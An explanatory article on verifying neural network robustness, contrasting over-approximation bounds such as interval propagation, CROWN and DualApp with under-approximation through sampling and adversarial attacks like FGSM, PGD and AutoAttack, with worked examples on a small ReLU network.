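# Verifying the robustness of deep neural networks with under-approximation methods

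## What does under-approximation mean in neural network verification?

Neural network verification tries to prove or refute that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone tries. The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Image classifiers often lack robustness. A change too small for a person to see can make a network mislabel a picture it had recognised correctly.

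An under-approximation of a neural network's outputs is a set containing only outputs the network can produce on the permitted inputs, though perhaps not all of them. Most proofs of robustness use an over-approximation, in which the verifier (the program that does the proving) computes a set that is sure to contain every possible output and then checks the whole set. The simplest way to under-approximate is to run the network on a few inputs and record the results, which takes very little compute. One bad result is enough to disprove a claim that the network is robust on every permitted input, and under-approximations of other quantities inside the network can help to prove such a claim.

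### Networks, margins and robustness

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of neurons, from input to output, without loops. Each neuron computes its pre-activation value by taking a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adding a constant, called the bias. A hidden neuron applies an activation function to its pre-activation value. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older S-shaped functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), tanh and arctan, rise smoothly and flatten out at both ends. The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

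Robustness is always relative to a perturbation region, the set of changed inputs that count as small changes. Usually this is a box: every input that differs from the original x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. Let c be the class that the network assigns to x₀, and F_k(x) the score of class k on input x. The margin is

m(x) = F_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of F_k(x),

and the network is robust on the region exactly when the smallest margin there is positive. An input in the region with a margin of zero or below is a counterexample. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Two Approximations*, state the problem in this form, as a minimisation, and use two yardsticks for a method of proof. The certified lower bound is the largest ε for which the method proves robustness around an input, and the verified robustness ratio is the share of test inputs that it proves robust at a fixed ε.

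### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU is either active and copies its input, or inactive and returns zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program verifies it quickly. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states to check.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this difficulty can't be avoided in general, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. They translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three literals to be true. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the values of a clause's literals, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − t₁ − t₂ − t₃) equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up these results, and its value can reach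 the number of clauses only if some input satisfies them all. A fast exact verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out gaps in the original proof, which guesses an input and checks it without bounding how many digits the input might need. They repaired this by guessing the state of each ReLU and solving the resulting linear program. They also showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded.

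Deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes. This matters for under-approximation because running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, but unless NP equals coNP, some robust networks have no comparably short certificate of robustness.

For S-shaped activations, it is not known whether an exact algorithm exists. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that one exists for sigmoid and tanh networks if and only if a problem posed by Alfred Tarski has a positive answer. Tarski asked whether a procedure can decide all statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function, and the problem has been open since the 1950s. If a small error is allowed, finding the extreme outputs of such a network is again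 NP-complete.

### Enclosing the output: a worked example

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), which introduced PT-LiRPA, includes a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, no biases, and one output f that serves as the margin. The centre is (0, 1), where f = 6, and ε = 2, so x₁ ranges over [−2, 2] and x₂ over [−1, 3].

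Interval bound propagation carries these ranges forward one layer at a time. For each weighted sum it takes the worst end of every incoming interval:

| Quantity | Formula | Range | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 2x₁ + x₂ | [−5, 7] | a₁ in [0, 7] |
| p₂ | −3x₁ + 4x₂ | [−10, 18] | a₂ in [0, 18] |
| q₁ | 4a₁ − 2a₂ | [−36, 28] | b₁ in [0, 28] |
| q₂ | 2a₁ + a₂ | [0, 32] | b₂ in [0, 32] |
| f | −2b₁ + b₂ | [−56, 32] | none |

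For instance, the lower end of q₁ is 4·0 − 2·18 = −36, and the lower end of f is −2·28 + 0 = −56. Computing these intervals takes about as much computation as two passes through the network, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019).

The exact range of f, which Marzari and colleagues computed with a complete solver, is only about [−33, 18.9], with the minimum at (2, 1.5) and the maximum at (6/7, 3). The interval bound overshoots because it treats the neurons of a layer as if they could vary independently. Reaching −56 would require b₁ = 28 and b₂ = 0, but no input gives both, because the first needs a₁ = 7 and the second needs a₁ = 0. The bound can get looser with depth. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) concede that it can be quite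 weak on general networks, though they showed that suitable training can make it tight.

Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence between neurons. It replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one above it and one below it, over the neuron's approximation domain [l, u]. This domain is an over-estimate of the range of the neuron's pre-activation value. If a ReLU's domain lies entirely on one side of zero, the function is already straight there, so the replacement loses nothing. If the domain straddles zero, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope between 0 and 1. For S-shaped functions, the lines are tangents or chords, depending on which way the curve bends.

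Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built the method CROWN on this idea. It starts at the output and substitutes lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In the example, q₁ has the domain [−36, 28], so b₁ lies below the line 0.4375q₁ + 15.75. Because b₁ enters f with a negative weight, this upper line yields a lower bound on f. The value q₂ is never negative, so b₂ = q₂. Hence

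f ≥ −2(0.4375q₁ + 15.75) + q₂ = −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5.

Now a₁ has a negative weight and needs its upper line, 0.583p₁ + 2.92. The weight of a₂ is positive, which calls for a lower line, and Marzari and colleagues give it slope 0, so that a₂ ≥ 0. The result is

f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.88,

which is smallest at (2, 3), where it equals −42. The same procedure for the upper bound gives 24.3, so CROWN encloses the output in [−42, 24.3]. Xue and colleagues measure overestimation as the excess length of an interval divided by its true length. By that measure the interval bound is about 70% too long and the CROWN bound about 28%.

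The line that fits one neuron best does not always give the best bound on the output. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the lower slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU, which is slope 1 for a₂. With the other lines unchanged, the lower bound on f then drops to −66, which is worse than the interval bound. Xue and colleagues cite experiments on larger networks that show the same effect.

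Relaxation makes verification faster. Zhang and colleagues certified a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, at a time when the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network of 300. Exact and hybrid tools have improved a great deal since, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

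### What an enclosure and a sample can settle

Let R be the set of outputs that the network produces on the perturbation region, O an over-approximation of R, and U an under-approximation of R. Then U lies inside R, and R lies inside O. An output is safe if its margin is positive.

If every output in O is safe, so is every output in R, and the network is robust. If U contains an unsafe output, the network can produce that output, so it is not robust. But if O contains an unsafe output and U contains none, we can't tell whether the network is robust, because the unsafe part of O may belong to R or may have been added by the over-approximation. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UR4NNV*, call this the "unknown dilemma" and turn to under-approximation because of it.

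All of these cases occur in the small network above. Marzari and colleagues set ε = 2. The other rows use the same arithmetic for smaller regions around (0, 1).

| ε | Interval bound O | Exact range R | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [4.7, 7.3] | [5.3, 6.7] | yes |
| 0.3 | [−5.5, 9.9] | [1.7, 8.1] | yes |
| 0.35 | [−8.65, 10.55] | [−0.35, 8.45] | no |
| 2 | [−56, 32] | [−33, 18.9] | no |

At ε = 0.1 the enclosure is positive throughout, which proves robustness without any samples. At ε = 2 the enclosure can't settle the question, but a single run at (2, 1.5) returns −33, which shows that the network is not robust.

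In the two middle rows, ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.35, the enclosure extends below zero. At ε = 0.3 no counterexample exists, so random sampling will never find one. At ε = 0.35 counterexamples exist, but they fill only about one part in 3,000 of the region, in one corner, and a thousand uniform random samples would miss them about seven times in ten. An interval bound and a thousand samples will therefore often produce the same evidence at both radii, although the network is robust at the first and not at the second. The network is robust up to ε ≈ 0.341, but interval bounds prove this only up to about 0.215.

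Shrinking O or enlarging U can resolve an undecided case. The usual way to enlarge U is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for the output with the lowest margin by following the gradient instead of sampling at random. Branch and bound shrinks O by splitting the problem into smaller ones and bounding each separately.

### Which object is under-approximated

So far U has been a set of outputs. The term "under-approximation" also applies to other objects, and the object determines what an under-approximation can prove.

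Liang and colleagues under-approximate the output set. The exact output region of a ReLU network is a union of polytopes (flat-sided bodies), usually far too many to list, and their algorithm constructs polytopes that lie inside that region. Each polytope contains infinitely many outputs that the network can produce, whereas a sample gives only one. The method is still used to refute safety, because a polytope that extends outside the safe set proves a violation.

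Other methods under-approximate the range of a single neuron. In the example at ε = 2, the exact range of q₁ is [−36, 22]. Running the network at (0, 1) and (2, 1.5) gives q₁ = −4 and q₁ = 22. Since the network is continuous and the region is connected, q₁ also takes every value in between, so [−4, 22] is a genuine under-estimated domain. (This argument works for one number at a time. A box drawn around sampled outputs in several dimensions can easily contain points that the network never produces.)

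A hidden neuron's range affects a robustness proof only through the relaxation. At ε = 0.3 the interval method puts q₁ in [−11.8, 3.8], and with that domain the linear relaxation bounds f from below by −1.9, so the proof fails. With the exact range of q₁, [−9.4, 1.4], the same relaxation gives a lower bound of 1.7, which is the true minimum. But Xue and colleagues note that computing exact ranges is as hard as verification itself. Sampling approaches the exact range from inside, but the sampled range can't simply replace the enclosure in a proof, because lines that bound the activation function on part of its range may not bound it on the rest. Xue and colleagues' tool DualApp uses the under-estimated domain to choose the lines and the full approximation domain to check them. Marzari and colleagues use sampled ranges directly and accept a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

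An under-approximation of a set of safe inputs, by contrast, proves safety. This set is a preimage, the set of inputs whose outputs satisfy a given condition, and every input in the under-approximation must certainly belong to it. Samples cannot establish that, so the proof needs an over-approximation of the outputs. Akinwande et al. (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, combine the two for networks that steer a physical system. They take a box with centre c and radii r that contains all the suitable starting states, shrink it to c ± ρr with ρ between 0 and 1, and look for the largest ρ at which an over-approximation of the resulting states still fits inside the target set. Another of their procedures uses samples to propose a box, which must then be confirmed with an over-approximation.

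The small network is not robust at ε = 2, and a verifier that answers only yes or no would report nothing more. Interval bounds also show that f is at least 1 on the square of radius 0.2 around (0, 1), so that square is an under-approximation of the safe inputs. It covers only 1% of the ε = 2 region, and the remaining 99% contains both safe and unsafe inputs.

### Sound, complete and SAT

A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers robust or not robust. Exact solvers aim to be both. A verifier that relies on a single over-approximation is sound but incomplete, since it sometimes answers "unknown". A bare search for counterexamples is also trivially sound, because it never declares any network robust.

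Papers define "sound" differently, so it is worth checking which error the word rules out in each one. Isac and colleagues also require a sound algorithm's reported counterexamples to be correct, and they call an algorithm complete if it always terminates. Liang and colleagues prove their construction sound, meaning that its polytopes stay inside the true set. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) applies "sound" to a computed set that covers every real output, which is nearly the reverse.

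Theoretical soundness also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations in the environment where they run. Rounding also affects counterexamples when the margin is very close to zero. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's annual competition tightened its rules for this reason. A submitted input must now lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output meets the condition for a violation only up to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool that claims a proof.

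The labels SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) cause the most confusion because papers use them in opposite ways. Katz and colleagues, Isac and colleagues and the competition all pose the query as a search for an input that breaks the property, so SAT means that a counterexample exists and UNSAT means that the property, such as robustness, holds. In the UR4NNV paper, Liang and colleagues use the labels the other way round, so SAT means that the network satisfies the property and UNSAT means that it violates it.

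## How do gradient attacks and sampling show that a network is not robust?

A single counterexample, usually called an adversarial example, shows that a network is not robust. One forward pass (running the network once from input to output) is enough to confirm it. The output of that run is the smallest possible under-approximation, a set with one member. Finding the input is the hard part, and a method that searches for one is called an attack.

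A counterexample also gives an upper bound on the true robustness radius. If none of its coordinates differs from the original by more than d, the network is not robust at radius d or any larger radius, so the true radius is at most d. The nearest counterexample found so far gives the best bound. In the small network from the previous section, whose centre is (0, 1), the point (1.5, 0) has margin −18 and gives the bound 1.5. On the straight line from this point to the centre, the margin reaches zero at about (0.385, 0.743), which lowers the bound to 0.385. Repeatedly halving the line finds this second point in about a dozen forward passes. Interval bounds prove that the network is robust up to radius 0.215, so the true radius, which is about 0.341, is known to lie between 0.215 and 0.385.

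### One signed step

The gradient of the margin lists how fast the margin changes as each input coordinate rises. If the margin were a linear function, the worst input in the region would be easy to find: move every coordinate by the full ε, down where the gradient is positive and up where it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed treating a network as if it were linear and doing exactly this. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

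x′ = x₀ − ε · sign(∇m(x₀)).

The method was written for the training loss, which the step raises, but the idea is the same. It needs one forward pass to evaluate the network and one backward pass, from output to input, to compute the gradient. The backward pass usually takes as much computation as one or two forward passes. Checking the result takes another forward pass.

For logistic regression, which is linear up to its last step, FGSM finds the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested it on a maxout network, which has piecewise linear activations, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. When they allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of its range, the network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

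On the small network at ε = 2, however, it fails to find an adversarial input. The margin at the centre is 6 and the gradient is (1, 6), so the step leads to (−2, −1). If the gradient stayed constant, the margin would fall to −8 there, but it is actually 2 because the first hidden neuron switches off along the way and the gradient changes. The step also moves x₁ in the wrong direction, since every input with a negative margin has a positive x₁.

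Random sampling does much better in this case. About 34% of the region has a negative margin, so the probability that ten uniform samples all miss that part is only about 1.6%. Testing them takes ten forward passes and no gradients.

### Repeated steps and restarts

Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇m(xₜ))).

α is the step size, and Π returns the point to the perturbation region by clipping any coordinate that is out of range. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so 20 runs of 100 steps need 2,000 of each.

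Smaller steps don't guarantee success either. From the centre of the small network's input region, with α = 1, the search moves to (−1, 0), where the margin is 3, and then to (0, −1), where it is 0. Both neurons of the first layer are inactive there, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. This tie between two classes counts as a counterexample, but an attack that requires the wrong class to score strictly higher would be stuck on a plateau that covers 5.7% of the region.

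A different starting point solves the problem. From (0.5, 1), where the margin is 0.5, the same procedure reaches (1.5, 0) with margin −18 and then (2, 1) with margin −30. It then alternates between (2, 1) and (2, 2), where the margin is −26. Halving the step size at (2, 1) takes it to (2, 1.5), where the margin reaches its true minimum of −33.

Restarts matter even more when counterexamples are rare, as they are at ε = 0.35. With steps of 0.05, PGD reaches them from about 9.6% of starting points and otherwise settles near (−0.33, 0.65), a local minimum with a margin of about 3.6. Ten random starts therefore succeed about 64% of the time and, at 20 steps each, take 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Six hundred uniform samples take about as much computation but succeed only about 18% of the time.

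*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives some evidence about how common such hidden minima are in real networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack based only on gradients would find much worse inputs than PGD does, but acknowledged that their experiments did not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

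The conjecture held up fairly well for their own networks, which had learned from PGD counterexamples in a procedure called adversarial training. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no counterexample. This was originally 89.62% on MNIST and 47.04% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A later and more varied group of attacks lowered these figures only to 88.50% and 44.04%.

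### Why AutoAttack combines four searches

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a group of attacks they designed after finding that many published robustness figures came from tests that used weak attacks. They traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the loss it usually optimises.

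The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions. To reverse this, Croce and Hein divided the scores of one CIFAR-10 network by a constant, and PGD became much more effective. They also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that such rescaling cannot affect. It is the negative margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so a common factor cancels out.

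They built a version of PGD, called APGD, that doesn't require the user to choose a step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, which spans the whole region, and checks progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint have improved the loss, or if the search has stagnated, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. In the small network, this kind of halving took the search from −30 to −33.

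AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a targeted form of DLR, each aimed at a different wrong class. It also runs two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the nearest counterexample instead of the worst one in a fixed region, so it directly lowers the upper bound on the robustness radius. Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Square Attack uses no gradients.

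The table gives the approximate work for one image that withstands all four attacks. The last column shows how many percentage points more robust accuracy each attack left than the best of the four, on the deterministic network in the evaluation where it did worst.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 900 | under 12 |
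| FAB, targeted | 1,800 | 900 | 59 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 70 |
| All four | 7,800 | 1,900 | none |

The shortfalls explain why a single attack is a poor basis for a robustness claim. One CIFAR-10 defence had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 89.48%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to zero. On another network, Square Attack was the most effective single attack, reducing accuracy to 20.44% when no gradient attack got it below 32%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

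Croce and Hein measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, their result was within 0.03 points of the published figure. That network's original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 forward and 36,000 backward passes per image.

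AutoAttack does not find every counterexample, and its designers presented it as a minimum test for new defences. Other attacks sometimes do better, so the public leaderboard RobustBench lists the best known accuracy next to the accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it.

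### Searching without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, showed that a search can be effective using only the network's scores. Their attack first changes every pixel by +ε or −ε in vertical stripes. At each iteration it picks a square at a random position and proposes a new change of +ε or −ε inside it, with one sign for each colour channel. It keeps the new image only if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. Each iteration requires one forward pass.

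The attack visits only corners of the perturbation region, except where limits on pixel values prevent it, because Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful changes usually use the full ε on every pixel. This restriction can miss the lowest margin. In the small network at ε = 2, the true minimum of −33 lies on an edge, while the best corner, (2, −1), has margin −18, which is enough to refute robustness.

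The paper proves that, for smooth functions and suitable random steps, random search reaches points where the gradient is almost zero, which may be local minima or saddle points. The attack's square-shaped steps don't directly satisfy the conditions of the proof. In experiments on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, the attack nevertheless needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer runs of the network than the best earlier gradient-free attack.

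Square Attack is a random search that builds each proposal on the best image found so far. In high dimensions, this gives it a decisive advantage over drawing independent samples.

### Why independent samples fail in high dimension

For a linear margin with n inputs whose weights all have the same size w, a signed step lowers the margin by εwn, because every coordinate contributes in the same direction. In a uniform random change, the contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their expected sum is zero. The standard deviation of the sum is only εw√(n/3), so the signed step is √(3n) standard deviations from the mean, or about 2.4 for two inputs and about 48 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

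If the margin at the centre is half of what the signed step can remove, the step succeeds for any number of inputs n. A uniform sample succeeds one time in eight with two inputs, but with 784 inputs its chance is below one in 10⁴² by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers.

The same cancellation makes training on random noise a weak defense. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM counterexamples, while a network trained on FGSM counterexamples misclassified 17.9%.

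Real networks are not linear, and some have counterexamples common enough for sampling to find. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan (2025) sampled inputs within a Euclidean distance of 4 from each of 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images. In two hours they found 10,798 misclassified samples for one network and 554 for another. They also found 1,310 in two hours for ResNet50, a large ImageNet classifier. Sampling suited their purpose of counting many different errors over many images, which an attack that stops at the first counterexample cannot do.

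They also tried sampling only from the surface of the region, reasoning that larger changes cause more errors. This helped only slightly. In 784 dimensions, about 86% of a ball of radius 4 lies more than 3.99 from the centre, so nearly all uniform samples are already close to the surface. They miss errors because they lie in the wrong direction from the centre.

### When the gradient misleads

Some networks withstand gradient attacks only because their gradients are useless to the attacker, a problem called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker who knows the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the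 perturbation limits set in the defences' own papers.

The remedies depend on the cause:

- A defence may process the input with an operation that has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real operation in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the operation only cleans up the image slightly, the identity function will do.
- A defence may add randomness, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. This makes each step more expensive, and Croce and Hein used 20 gradient computations per step for such defences.
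- A defence may run a long optimisation loop on the input, through which gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables and avoids differentiating through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or an attack without gradients better than one with them. Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, may find counterexamples that gradient attacks miss. An attack may fail on some images even when the allowed change is unlimited, or its success may not increase as the allowed change grows. The small network at ε = 2 shows the random sampling sign without any defence, since random samples easily find negative margins while the search from the centre stalls at zero.

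A network that shows none of these signs may still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues said that the list might be incomplete, but others began using it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the list does not cover every case of masking (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022).

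Gradient masking affects only the search for counterexamples. If an attack on a masked network finds one, that counterexample still disproves robustness, because a forward pass confirms it without using the gradient.

### Checking a counterexample

To validate a counterexample, one checks that the input lies in the perturbation region, runs the network on it and computes the margin. The input must also be possible. When Downing and Bultan sampled around MNIST images without limiting pixels to their permitted values, they had to reject every sample. Clipping the pixels to those limits solved the problem.

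The check should use the input exactly as the network will receive it. The nearest counterexample in the small network is (14/41, 27/41), or about (0.34146, 0.65854), and its margin is exactly zero. Rounded to three decimals, it becomes (0.341, 0.659), which has a margin of +0.019 and is no longer a counterexample. Images raise the same problem because they often store only 256 levels per pixel, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. An attack that works with finer values should round its result and run the network again. Rounding of this size would not eliminate a counterexample with a margin of −33.

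The network's arithmetic also rounds, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore assign different classes to an input whose margin is close to zero.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier practically sound only if it bounds the output that the deployed program computes. An attack can exploit a verifier that doesn't meet this standard. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented techniques that efficiently find inputs showing that two verifiers are unsound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certification that accounts for the executed arithmetic. If a validated counterexample contradicts a proof, the program on which it ran is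 not robust, whatever the result would be in exact arithmetic. It's therefore best to check counterexamples on the software and hardware that will be in use.

### What a failed search leaves open

If an attack finds no counterexample, the lowest margin it has seen is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a positive value doesn't prove robustness, however long the search took. Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none can. A failed search with independent uniform samples does support a statistical bound on how much of the region could be unsafe, but a failed gradient search doesn't, because its points are not independent draws from the region.

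Mądry and colleagues suggest a weaker kind of assurance, modelled on cryptography. Cryptography assumes that an attacker has limited computing power, and a network might similarly count as secure against attackers who use only gradients. This standard is reasonable for engineering if the conjecture about PGD holds for the network in question. When it doesn't hold, a single gradient attack can be badly misleading, as the 89-point failure in the table shows.

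Over a whole test set, robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the share of images proved robust is a lower bound. The two can be close, as they were for the MNIST network that resisted AutoAttack best in 2020, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. This network had been trained to make proofs easier. Its accuracy was 93.96% under attack, and a verifier proved 93.32%. The gap of 0.64 percentage points is about 64 of the 10,000 test images, for which the attacks had found no counterexample and the verifier had found no proof. Croce and Hein noted at the time that on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, provable defences were not yet competitive with the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack.

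Leading verifiers still leave some instances undecided, and Marzari and colleagues tested their 2025 method on such instances from the annual verification competition. If the network is robust on one of these instances, only a tighter proof can settle it.

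## How can under-estimated neuron ranges tighten a proof of robustness?

A proof by linear relaxation can fail on a robust network because the straight lines that bound the activation functions lie too far from them. DualApp, Xue and colleagues' tool for networks with S-shaped activations, uses each neuron's under-estimated domain to choose better lines. It checks these lines on the full approximation domain, so the result is still a proof.

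### How errors grow from layer to layer

In the first hidden layer, a verifier can compute each neuron's approximation domain exactly because the pre-activation value is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently. In later layers, it computes the domain from the linear bounds on earlier neurons, so the domain is usually wider than the neuron's true range. Linear bounds that must hold over a wider interval tend to lie further from the activation function, which widens the intervals in the next layer.

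Xue and colleagues prove two theorems about this dependence:

- If one set of lines is at least as close to the activation functions as another at every point, it gives later neurons approximation domains that are at least as precise. The looser lines permit every combination of neuron values that the closer lines permit, and perhaps more, so they can only widen the range.
- If one approximation domain lies inside another, then for any pair of lines that is valid on the larger domain, some pair on the smaller domain is at least as close to the function.

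The second theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular rule for drawing lines will find better ones when the domain shrinks. Lines that are valid on the larger domain are also valid on the smaller one, so a verifier could satisfy the theorem by keeping them.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, an earlier version of the same work, traced the errors through a sigmoid network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and two outputs:

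| Quantity | True range | Computed range | Excess length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, both neurons | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 0% |
| Second hidden layer, neuron 1 | [0.857, 3.142] | [0.684, 3.304] | 14.7% |
| Second hidden layer, neuron 2 | [−0.266, 1.266] | [−0.432, 1.429] | 21.5% |
| Output 1 | [0.127, 0.392] | [0.039, 0.495] | 72.1% |
| Output 2 | [−1.301, −0.924] | [−1.394, −0.746] | 71.9% |

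Xue and colleagues then tested 50,000 variants of this network, with different weights and input intervals, using the line-drawing rules of four earlier tools. They report over-estimation above 400% in the hidden neurons and around 50% at the outputs. Most of the output figures fell between 50% and 100%, but more than a tenth exceeded 300%. They explain the smaller figure at the outputs partly by the fact that activation functions normalise values. A sigmoid, for example, stays between 0 and 1 however wide its input interval is. The figure for the hidden neurons is hard to reconcile with the table, since it includes the first hidden layer, where the input intervals are exact. It may measure how far the lines overshoot the activation function's values.

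Even with the exact range of every hidden neuron, a linear program on the last layer would not always settle robustness, although the paper also claims that it would. In the small ReLU network from the first section, at ε = 2, b₁ ranges exactly over [0, 22] and b₂ can be as low as 0. These ranges alone give f = −2b₁ + b₂ ≥ −44, while the true minimum is −33. The bound is loose because it assumes b₁ = 22 and b₂ = 0 can occur together, and they can't.

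### Choosing a line with two intervals

For each neuron, DualApp computes an approximation domain [l_over, u_over] by linear relaxation and an under-estimated domain [l_under, u_under] from random samples or gradient steps. The true domain contains the second interval and lies inside the first. Let σ be the activation function, σ′ its slope, and k the slope of the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the curve on the approximation domain:

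k = (σ(u_over) − σ(l_over)) / (u_over − l_over).

An S-shaped function is steepest at its inflection point, which is at zero for all three functions here. To the left of zero the function is convex, so its tangents lie below the curve, and to the right it is concave, so its tangents lie above the curve. The curve can't be steeper than the chord at both ends, which leaves three cases.

**Case I: σ′(l_over) < k < σ′(u_over).** Most of the interval lies on the convex side. The upper line is the chord,

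h_U(x) = σ(u_over) + k(x − u_over).

For the lower line, DualApp tries the tangent at l_under. Let d be the point whose tangent passes through the right end of the curve, (u_over, σ(u_over)). A tangent to the left of d stays below the curve on the whole approximation domain, while one to the right of d may cross it. Hence

h_L(x) = σ(l_under) + σ′(l_under)(x − l_under), if l_under < d,

h_L(x) = σ(d) + σ′(d)(x − d), otherwise.

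**Case II: σ′(l_over) > k > σ′(u_over).** This case mirrors Case I. The chord is the lower line, and the upper line is the tangent at u_under if that tangent is valid. Otherwise, DualApp uses the tangent that passes through the left end of the curve.

**Case III** applies when σ′(l_over) < k and σ′(u_over) < k. The interval extends well to both sides of zero, and the chord crosses the curve. DualApp sets the lower line as in Case I and the upper line as in Case II.

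The printed formulas for Cases II and III seem to contain a slip. They make the fallback upper line pass through the curve at l_under, but such a line can dip below the curve between l_over and l_under. The fallback line must pass through the curve at l_over to be valid.

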